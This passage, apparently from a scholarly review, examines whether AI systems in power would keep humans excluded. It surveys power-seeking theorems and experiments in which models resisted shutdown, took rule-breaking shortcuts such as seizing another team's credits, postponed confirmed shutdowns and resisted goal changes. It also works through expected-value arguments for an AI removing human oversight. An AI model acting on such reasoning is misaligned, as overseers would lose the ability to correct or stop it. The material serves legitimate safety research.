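Even in this model, the option with less power is sometimes better for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one route can reach three final states and another can reach only two of them. The first route offers more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the second is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the extra state is the best one.

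The theorem assumes that agents act optimally and can observe everything relevant, which is rarely true of real systems. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others, partly because designers try to choose good rewards. They conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but do not prove it.

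### Choosing between positions of more and less power

Tarsney uses decision trees instead of assuming that agents collect rewards state by state. A tree branches at each choice and each chance event until it reaches a final outcome, and it must have at least three possible outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome some probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries from its position in the tree.

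His "random agent" gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and follows the plan with the highest expected utility. Its utilities come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- It is regular, so it rules out no region of possible utilities in advance.
- It gives no probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally, because such an agent would have no goals.

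Tarsney adds no other conditions, so his results must hold for every distribution that meets them.

He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between a more powerful position and a less powerful one. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Which of these hold depends on what "more powerful" means, and he considers four definitions.

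| Definition | Position A is more powerful than position B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | A's range of lotteries extends beyond B's in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A would include B's range, and more, if some outcomes swapped labels | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A's range would extend beyond B's in every direction if some outcomes swapped labels | Strict |

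An example with three outcomes shows the difference between the first two. Suppose the Earth will end up covered in computers that prove theorems, in wild land, or in launch sites for probes. An AI system can guarantee any of the three from position A, but only theorems or wild land from position B. Leaving ties aside, a third of random agents like probes best, and they all choose A. The others can get their favourite outcome from either position, so they choose at random. Overall, two thirds choose A, which makes power by inclusion strictly but not absolutely convergent.

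Now suppose the system can make any one outcome 60 per cent likely with humans in power, leaving the others at 20 per cent each. Without humans in power, it can make any one outcome 90 per cent likely, leaving the others at 5 per cent each. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes does better without humans in power. For an agent that values theorems at 1 and everything else at 0, expected value would rise from 0.6 to 0.9. It would accept any risk of complete failure below one in three to remove humans from power, since (1 − 1/3) × 0.9 = 0.6.

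The permuted definitions compare positions that lead to different outcomes, and they give weaker results. Tarsney shows why with an example. Position B offers a single lottery: a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, 1/3 of the second and 1/6 of the third. Position A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If the first two outcomes swapped labels, A would offer B's lottery plus another. But the third outcome has the same chance in every lottery, so an agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers the first outcome or the second. Half of random agents prefer the first and choose B, while the rest choose A. A's extra lottery doesn't lead more agents to choose A, because it appeals only to those who would have chosen A without it.

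Keeping humans out of power preserves nearly all the options AI systems would have if they let humans in, and may preserve others as well. The systems can usually let humans in later, but if they let humans in now, they may never be able to remove them. Waiting still rules out some outcomes, since systems that wait until next year can't return humans to power this year.

Interiority is the only definition that covers practically every goal, but it cannot apply to exclusion if an agent might value human power itself. AI systems could make it certain that humans regained power by giving it back. Exclusion can't make that outcome more than certain, so it can't improve on readmission in every direction. Tarsney accepts that inclusion and interiority will rarely rank real choices exactly, because nearly every action closes off some possibility that another would leave open.

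### Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents

A better definition of power would not remove this limit. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what random agents tend to choose. For any ranking, there are pairs of positions where his three conditions do not determine which one an agent is more likely to prefer.

An agent could be in either of two positions, each with three possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, and the other two are then equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome 60 per cent likely, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. An easy-to-please agent values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Its expected value is 1 in the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, and 0.8 in the second. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and two at 0. Its expected value is 0.5 in the first position and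 0.6 in the second.

More generally, an agent prefers the first position here if it values its middle outcome at more than a third of the way from its worst to its best. Which position most agents would choose depends on how many of them value their middle outcome that highly.

The same could be true of sharing power with humans. Suppose human oversight would prevent an AI system's worst mistakes but also slow its work. An easy-to-please system might then prefer to share power, while a hard-to-please system might prefer to rule alone. If we knew only that power is useful, we could not tell which system was more likely.

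Tarsney argues that much of this difficulty disappears when an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can always get its favourite outcome, so no other position can be better for it. Perfect certainty is probably impossible, but expected utility changes smoothly as the lotteries available to the agent change, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. He expects most agents to be tempted by it unless they could do very well without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. His results predict much less in a world like the present one, where many agents share power and even the strongest can't come close to controlling everything.

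This supports Usefulness best when a single AI system, or a closely coordinated group, already holds decisive power. Such a system has already done most of the work of getting near-absolute power, and sharing power with humans again would mean giving some of it up. Even then, a system that needs only one garden might do almost as well with less power. If many rival systems share power, none of them has near-absolute power to lose, and humans might be another party to bargain with.

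### Biases rather than guarantees

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives an agent random desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He assigns a value to every way the world could turn out. Each value is drawn independently, with the same average and an equal chance of falling any given distance above or below it. He mostly describes these possible worlds in enough detail to include what the agent did, so an agent may care how an outcome comes about. For example, it might prefer a world in which it proved fewer theorems but did not exclude anyone.

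On these assumptions, an agent making a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. This does not contradict Tarsney's results, which depend on one position leaving more for the agent to choose later. But Gallow finds three biases when he considers larger or repeated choices.

The agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, if it has at least three acts to choose from and the random values follow a normal distribution. An act with many possible results is worth their average, which is usually middling, while an act with one certain result has the value of that result, which may be very good or very bad. The more certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst available. In one illustration with three acts, the agent's chances of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

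An agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, but if it changes its desires now, it will certainly choose *a*. It then compares three worlds: *a* with changed desires, *a* with its present desires, and *b* with its present desires. If the three values come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires two times in three.

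The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, for much the same reason that Pac-Man goes right.

All three biases might favour excluding people from power, but not strongly. Giving people a say probably leaves more to chance than continuing to rule without them. Gallow warns against the similar inference that an AI system would exterminate people to make the future more predictable, since people might respond unpredictably to the attempt. His warning applies less to systems that have already ruled securely for a long time. The bias towards keeping desires favours exclusion if people would retrain the system. The bias towards having more choices later could favour including or excluding people because, as Gallow points out, other agents tend to force more decisions.

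He also stresses that one option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either. He proves that when an agent has *n* acts to choose from, its chance of choosing any given one is at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. If readmitting humans were one of three options, a random agent would choose it at least a quarter of the time.

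An agent biased towards keeping its options open may still close them eventually. In a game that Gallow describes, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With a hundred prizes of independent value, the agent has only a 1 per cent chance of taking the first, but it will very probably take one of them eventually. Suppose that AI systems decide every year for a century whether to readmit humans for good. If readmitting humans in each year has an independent random value, and so does never readmitting them, the systems are equally likely to prefer any of the 101 options. The probability that they readmit humans at some point is then 100/101.

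This is not a sensible forecast, because systems that dislike human power in year 40 will probably still dislike it in year 41. If the systems valued every date equally, the probability would be 1/2. The probability depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Thorstad raises the same problem for theorems about shutdown.

### Agents that expect their goals to change

Tarsney assumes that random agents are certain their utilities will not change. This is a standard assumption in decision theory, but it matters here because the argument about permanence concerns AI systems whose goals do change.

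His results could still apply to each system in a long sequence. Each might wrongly be certain that its own goals would last. A system that foresaw its goals changing would have to think differently about power, because any power it kept would eventually serve other goals.

Suppose the theorem-proving systems expect that in ten years their successors will care only about wild land and will switch off every computer. Suppose also that humans, if readmitted to power now, would prevent this and devote a tenth of the computers to mathematics for the next thousand years. The systems would then have a reason to readmit humans, even though humans would take most of their computers, because doing so would yield the equivalent of a hundred years of full-scale mathematics, compared with ten if the systems ruled alone. Preventing the change in goals would be better still, so this reason applies only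 if the systems can foresee the change but not stop it.

### Random goals and trained goals

All these results concern goals drawn at random, but the goals of real AI systems come from training. Under Tarsney's symmetry condition, an agent that wants people to suffer is as likely as one that wants them to flourish, whereas developers try hard to avoid the first and produce the second. Tarsney does not claim that real goals resemble random draws.

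*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) brings the theorems somewhat closer to real training. It assumes that a system learns a goal consistent with everything it did in training, and draws that goal at random from all that qualify. There can be many. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, so wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit their training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

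Krakovna and Kramar then put the system in a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue. If it continues, it can reach any of *n* states that it can keep returning to. Training did not involve any of these states, so rearranging their values does not affect how well a goal fits the training. Any goal that favours shutdown must value the shutdown state more highly than each of the *n* others. Swapping its value with that of any one of them produces a goal that favours continuing, which gives *n* such goals. So for every goal that favours shutdown, at least *n* favour avoiding it. The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is therefore at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90 per cent with nine such states and 99 per cent with ninety-nine.

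These figures are much closer to "almost any goal" than a bare majority is. But they assume that the system values future rewards highly, that no reward can be negative, and that the new situation does not lead back to any state the system met in training. The last assumption is quite plausible for AI systems that rule a world unlike anything in their training.

The assumption that a system's goals are drawn at random from all those that fit its training is harder to defend. If a system has learned to defer to people in thousands of familiar situations, that may well affect what it values in unfamiliar ones. The theorem assumes that it doesn't, since it treats every rearrangement of the unfamiliar values as equally likely. Counting possible goals can't show how far deference carries over to new situations, because that depends on how training works.

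## Whether AI systems act on the incentive

An AI system in power might have a goal that excluding humans would help, and still let them back in because it cared about something else as well. If the premise called Pursuit is true, this doesn't happen: where exclusion helps with the systems' goals, they maintain it. Thorstad gives the most detailed reasons for doubt. He divides instrumental convergence into three claims:

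- *Goal Realization.* Certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.* They would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization concerns individual goals, whereas Goal Pursuit concerns agents, which usually have several goals. For example, Thorstad would not rob a bank even though the money would be useful, because he has other goals too. In his paper on shutdown, he adds that predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them when they conflict. If a system values both proving theorems and respecting people's wishes, we can't predict what it will do just from the fact that power would help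 it prove theorems.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is harder still to establish because it depends on how far AI systems would go. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to be paid every month, but far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find world domination unappealing. Evidence that AI systems seek some extra resources is therefore weak evidence that they would take everything.

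*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea that an intelligent agent must have one overriding goal. People put themselves first in some situations and other people, animals or nature first in others, and a truly intelligent AI system would need similar flexibility. If that is right, AI systems in power might exclude people in one decade and give them authority in the next without any change in their underlying values.

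Pursuit requires less than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit in that the systems already hold power and people might live well under them. But it requires more consistency. A takeover could happen if a single system sought power once, so even a small tendency to seek it is alarming. Humans stay out of power permanently only if every system that ever rules keeps them out whenever it has the choice, since granting even one request in twenty would let them back in.

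### How misaligned a system would have to be

A common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that AI systems will probably be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people would not want them to have. Thorstad replies that misaligned systems could still be harmless. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would have no reason to disempower anyone.

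He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system gives some kinds of human disempowerment far less weight than it should. In "rapid swamping", the system values something else so highly that an achievable amount would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity.

Thorstad accepts that training often goes wrong. One agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But these were very simple systems. A language model has learned from text about nearly everything people know, and any current one can explain why collecting keys would be a mistake.

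The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, whether it would do this. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

This is good evidence that AI systems won't misunderstand people as badly as Russell's system does. It is weaker evidence that they won't exclude humans from power, because a system could understand that people objected and not care enough to stop. Still, Thorstad is right that the examples of the bucket and the keys don't show that training errors would grow into indifference about disempowering humanity.

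Thorstad makes a similar objection to Thornley's theorem about shutdown. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent has no preference about interfering with the button apart from the effects of doing so. Thorstad gives the example of walking his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it if Thorstad tells him to. An agent that respected human wishes could likewise prefer to stay on if nobody objected and to shut down if somebody did.

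Whether AI systems in power would have this kind of respect depends partly on how they gained power. If they seized it over people's objections, their respect for human wishes was evidently too weak to stop them. If people handed over one decision after another, the systems may never have been asked to give any back, and they might do so if asked.

### When power is cheap and nearly complete

Even if Thorstad were certain to get away with robbing a bank, he would gain only a limited amount of money. AI systems that already rule can keep nearly complete power while giving up almost nothing, so the gain might outweigh even real scruples about excluding people.

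The system in the earlier example would score 100 on its goal if no human had power. Suppose it also has a scruple about keeping people out, which it counts as a loss of 20 points. If people in power would have a 5 per cent chance of correcting it, it expects to score 95 by sharing power. Excluding them would gain it only 5 points, less than the 20-point loss, so it shares power. If they would have a 90 per cent chance of correcting it, it expects to score only 44 by sharing power. Excluding them would then gain it 56 points, more than the same 20-point loss, so it keeps them out.

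Suppose the same system, facing the same 90 per cent chance of correction, does not yet have power. It could try to take power, but half of such attempts fail and leave it with nothing. Success is worth 100 − 20 = 80, so trying is worth 40 on average. Leaving people in charge is worth 44 on average, so the system doesn't try. But if it already held power, it would keep it, because keeping it is worth 80. A system could therefore behave well while people are in charge and still never give power back if it gained it.

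*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supports the point that acquiring more options has drawbacks. Extra options can't make an agent worse off if getting them takes no time, effort or risk and leaves its existing options unchanged. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke resistance, which can cancel the benefit. Systems that already control everything would face far less delay and resistance than systems still trying to gain control.

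This reply to Thorstad works only if a large enough gain would outweigh an AI system's scruples. Some people would not rob a bank for any amount of money, and an AI system might rule out excluding humans from power in the same way. The gain needed might also grow with the harm, since wronging billions of people is much worse than robbing one bank. On the other hand, a system might have only a mild scruple about excluding people from power if they still lived comfortably. Instrumental convergence doesn't show how strong AI systems' scruples will be. That depends on how training shapes them, and experiments on current models provide some evidence.

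### What models do when breaking a rule would help

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven realistic computer tasks, such as preventing a budget shortfall from slowing down a cloud service. Each task had an official route and a shortcut that usually broke the rules, such as taking credits from another team without approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

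The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of these and took it about 17 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Vague rules raised the shortcut rate by 4.8 percentage points, and explicit permission raised it by 6.2. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

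Each task had two versions in which the rules permitted the shortcut, but the shortcut was useful in only one of them. Models took it about 8 per cent of the time when it was useful and about 0.5 per cent of the time when it wasn't. Usefulness therefore seems to affect what models do, as Pursuit requires.

But even when the official route was blocked, models took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five and usually left the task unfinished. For example, GPT-5.5 reported that the budget was still short and stopped. GLM-5.1, in the same position, instead took another team's credits and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

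Earlier research often lacked comparisons of this kind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to make sentences, but he found from recordings of the lessons that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming also relies too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions.

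Without a control, researchers may think an agent that acquires useful things is planning when it is only following an association. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that, in a simple grid world, always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced the agent's behaviour even though it no longer had a use.

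*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) also found low rates of power-seeking. Seven models ran a simulated computer system for 2,800 tasks, and the researchers looked for cases where a model acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination more than the task required. The corrected estimates ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent per model. The method probably missed little, because it detected every case in which the researchers had explicitly prompted a model to seek power. The models' resistance to having their goals changed was a more pronounced problem than power-seeking. This matters here because avoiding correction is one of the two main reasons an AI system might have to exclude humans.

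The tendency can also change a great deal during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at sixteen stages of training. At each stage the model answered the same 76 prompts, and another model judged whether its answers contained reasoning associated with evading shutdown, deceiving people or similar behaviour. The rate was 25 per cent after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, and fell to 12 per cent by the end.

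These figures are rough because two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak, and writing about evading shutdown is not the same as doing it. But they are evidence against the idea that rewarding a model for results always makes it more inclined to seek power.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

The best-known experiment on shutdown comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In the published version, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

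The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when they told it to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

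Thorstad finds the models' original resistance to shutdown unsurprising, because the researchers had given them a task and no reason to think that stopping served any purpose. Continuing would have caused no harm. Once the instructions covered shutdown, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a rival explanation, that the models had two conflicting instructions and it was unclear which mattered more. The researchers ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their test was strict, counting any response except an immediate request for the next problem as resistance. The model complied in 7 per cent of a thousand runs. Compliance rose to 84 per cent when the instructions included a warning that it must allow shutdown, and to 100 per cent when they clearly stated that shutdown came first.

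It still always complied when the researchers added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The clearer instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini. All three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they finished the task.

This is strong evidence that the models were not trying to survive for its own sake, but much weaker evidence against Pursuit, which requires only that a system act to prevent interference with its goals. The models resisted shutdown when it would interrupt their task and complied when it wouldn't. A commenter on the post suggests that the models may recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful but care more about following explicit instructions.

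If so, following instructions acts like one of Thorstad's scruples, and a strong one in most of these models. But AI systems that had excluded humans from power might not follow their instructions.

Models may also be unsure who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents doing software work. In the main experiment, the model could check whether a request came from its authorised operator. The researchers used fifty tasks or sessions from each of three collections and tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

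Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one collection, 1.4 per cent on another and 3.6 per cent on a third, Terminal-Bench 2. On two of the collections, the researchers also made the same requests without any way to check them. In a separate test on Terminal-Bench 2, they hid fake requests in files that the models read, and the right response was to carry on working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

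| Model | Did not comply, could check request | Did not comply, could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

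Much of the apparent resistance may therefore have come from doubt about who was asking, and some of that doubt was reasonable. Fable 5 often ignored requests it couldn't check, but it also ignored nearly all the fake ones.

Doubt about whether a request is genuine does not explain all the failures to comply. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. About a quarter of the failures in those sessions came with the explanation that the task mattered more. In another collection, Kimi K3 confirmed a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it, which is a very small-scale example of instrumental reasoning.

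Biyani and colleagues point out that their method can't detect a model that prevents people from making a request. AI systems that kept humans out of power would do something similar, since they would rarely need to refuse a shutdown request if nobody was in a position to make one.

### Changing only the goal

Usefulness and Pursuit together imply that AI systems with very different goals would all keep humans out of power in the same situation. To test this, researchers would have to change only the goal. They could give copies of one model the same tools, human overseer and opportunity to remove the overseer's veto, but assign one the goal of proving theorems, another restoring wild land and another launching probes. If nearly all the copies removed the veto, that would support the argument. If only some did, the goal would matter more than the argument implies.

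None of these experiments changed the model's final goal while keeping its circumstances the same. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed the circumstances of each task rather than the final goal, and they say that such evidence doesn't by itself establish convergence across final goals. Biyani and colleagues used the same six requests with many different tasks, but the surroundings changed along with the task, and every goal was a software task assigned to the model. Biyani and colleagues warn that models might resist more if they were pursuing misaligned goals acquired in training.

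Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Human Values Matter*. They simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that worked in factories and had to consume resources every day to stay alive. The agents could also give each other resources or attack one another. The researchers strengthened or weakened one value at a time, such as benevolence, tradition or power, and kept the community's rules the same.

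Weakening benevolence in every agent made the population collapse quickly. Changes to some values also led to deception and power-seeking. This suggests that values can restrain agents even when resources are scarce, which supports Thorstad. But the main measure was how many agents survived, and one of the values was power itself. Testing the argument would require comparing goals that have nothing to do with power.

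A test would also have to use a single model throughout, because models can behave very differently even when they have the same goal. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports trials in which two agents were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, while five other models never attacked. GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 per cent when the prompt described the situation as a game.

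Even a test that changed only the goal might reveal little if it used an ordinary current model. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so a model might leave the veto in place whatever its goal, for that reason alone. Researchers could learn more by testing models without this training in a simulation where the model already controls the resources and people ask for them back.

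## Goals that would give humans a share of power

AI systems in power would need scruples to let humans back in only if their goals gave them a reason to keep humans out. Some goals give no such reason, and a few give a reason to share power. The premise that exclusion helps with almost any goal (Usefulness) fails for goals like these. They protect human power to very different degrees, and the most obvious candidate, wanting humans to flourish, protects it least. (Whether changing goals would ever arrive at one of them, or stay there, is a separate question.)

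### Wanting humans to flourish

An AI system that wants humans to flourish has no reason to kill them but may still have a reason to rule them. Suppose AI systems run the hospitals, farms and police well, and expect that human governments would start wars and neglect epidemics. If they care only about how well people's lives go, they will keep those governments out of power.

This distinction between protecting people's welfare and protecting their authority is central to Clark's paper. It also applies to Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that AI systems should care for people as a mother cares for her child, because a loving mother doesn't let a small child run the household. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which models how a machine might learn and preserve such care, keeps the off switch outside the function that represents care. That seems wise, since a caring machine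 might still disable the switch.

Whether the gap closes depends on what welfare is. If it consists only of pleasant experience, people lose nothing when they lose authority, as long as they feel just as good. The philosopher James Griffin held that a person's welfare depends on desires that nobody has manipulated. On his view, an AI system that manipulates people into leaving it alone harms them, but Clark points out that the harm may fall on very few people, because the system needs to manipulate only those who can override it. Clark puts the staff of all the leading AI laboratories and their regulators at roughly 20,000 people out of 8.1 billion. If the system's goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, weighted equally, then even destroying the entire welfare of those 20,000 would reduce the total by only about 0.00025 per cent. The system would accept that loss for any larger gain. In a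 town of 10,000 people where 200 residents are overseers, the loss could reach 2 per cent.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum counts control over one's environment, including its politics, as part of a good life. On her view, everyone who lives under unaccountable rulers loses something, so the loss doesn't become negligible when the overseers are few. This matters most once AI systems have excluded everybody. Clark counts theories like Nussbaum's among those that close the gap, but they do so only if control carries enough weight. Suppose the guardians expect people's lives to score 70 out of 100 under AI rule, with nothing for control, and 65 under human government, including 10 for control, so they keep humans out. They would change their decision if they thought human government was a little better or control a little more important.

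### Not knowing what humans want

The robot in the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed, has a reason to let people stop it because it is unsure what they want. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains this reason with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking Alice into an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. If Rob books without asking, the expected value is 10. If Rob asks first, Alice will agree with a probability of 60 per cent, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the value is zero. Asking is therefore worth

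0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

which is 8 more than booking outright. The difference comes from the bad bookings that Alice prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking is never worse if the human decides rationally, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad for her. But the benefit of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. For example, if Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

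Occasional mistakes can cancel such a small benefit. Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice. When Rob is less sure what she wants, asking remains better unless Rob mistakes her yes for a no, or the reverse, more than about 31 per cent of the time. When Rob is more confident, an error rate of about 1.2 per cent is enough to make booking without asking better. AI systems that ruled for centuries would have time to become confident about what people want, so this reason for deferring to people could eventually disappear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with other ways to learn might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide.

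Neth also doubts that every AI system would value learning. An agent that gives special weight to the worst possible outcomes may turn down free information because it might be misleading. Even an agent that maximises expected value may turn it down if it isn't certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. Perfect revision is too hard to compute in general, so a sensible system would have some doubt about its own revisions.

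A different problem arises when an AI system knows things that people don't. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a perfectly rational human and an AI assistant want exactly the same thing: to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

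| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

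An assistant may bypass a rational human for her own benefit. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant observes everything the human does, it never needs to wait for her. Giving the human more information can even make the assistant wait less often. Their model covers a single decision, but AI systems that had run the world for a long time might well know everything relevant that people know.

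People's inconsistency matters too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the robot's action as a random draw that the human sees and the robot doesn't. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that the irrational human in the 2017 paper tries to make things as bad as possible for herself, which real people rarely do. They instead model people who try to choose well but have limited ability, and find that the robot stays under such a person's supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about her wishes. They also show that people can seem irrational when they aren't. Someone forced to choose between two things she can't compare may choose differently next time, and a robot might take this as evidence that her decisions are unreliable.

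Current training may not produce the right kind of uncertainty. Clark points out that a system can be uncertain about its objective in this sense only if the objective refers to something the system hasn't yet discovered, such as what people want. Knowing that people chose its goal isn't enough, because a theorem-proving system could know who built it and why and still care only about theorems. Even a system with the right uncertainty might accept being shut down but resist attempts to make it stop caring what people want.

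### Having no preference about shutdown

Thornley proposes removing the incentive to avoid shutdown, whatever a system's other goals, by training agents to have preferences only between courses of events with the same time until shutdown. A theorem-proving agent trained this way would prefer 50 theorems in ten years to 40 in ten years, but would have no preference between 50 in ten years and 500 in a century.

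Someone can lack a preference between two things without valuing them equally. A person torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician will probably still be torn if the medical school offers them an extra $100. If they had valued the two careers exactly equally, the money would have made them choose medicine. Thornley's agents lack a preference between longer and shorter lives in the same way, so small advantages don't make them favour either one. The argument that human override hinders nearly any goal assumes that an agent can rank all outcomes, and Clark accepts that it doesn't apply to these agents.

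Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this principle. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to delay the end of the game. They learned to choose nearly at random between shorter and longer games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in games of either length.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. If a longer game offers a thousand times as many coins, an agent trained this way still chooses it only about half the time. He compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because they would be better off keeping the money whether or not they went to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

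Thornley's proposal would remove only some of an AI system's reasons to keep humans out of power. Earlier, the expected loss from leaving people in power was *pL* + *r*, where *pL* was the expected loss from correction and *r* the loss from competition. The proposal removes the part of *pL* that comes from shutdown. People could still retrain the system without shortening its life, or take its electricity so it would prove fewer theorems each year. The system might exclude them for these reasons. But it would gain nothing by guarding its off switch just to avoid shutdown, and people who reached the switch could end its rule.

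### Wanting humans to have options

A goal can also refer directly to what people are able to do. Early work of this kind used "empowerment", a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It measures how much information a person's actions could carry about what happens next, so a person whose actions make no difference has no empowerment. Later researchers developed approximations that AI assistants could use to help people without guessing their goals.

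Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead count the goals that a person could achieve. They define a person's power as

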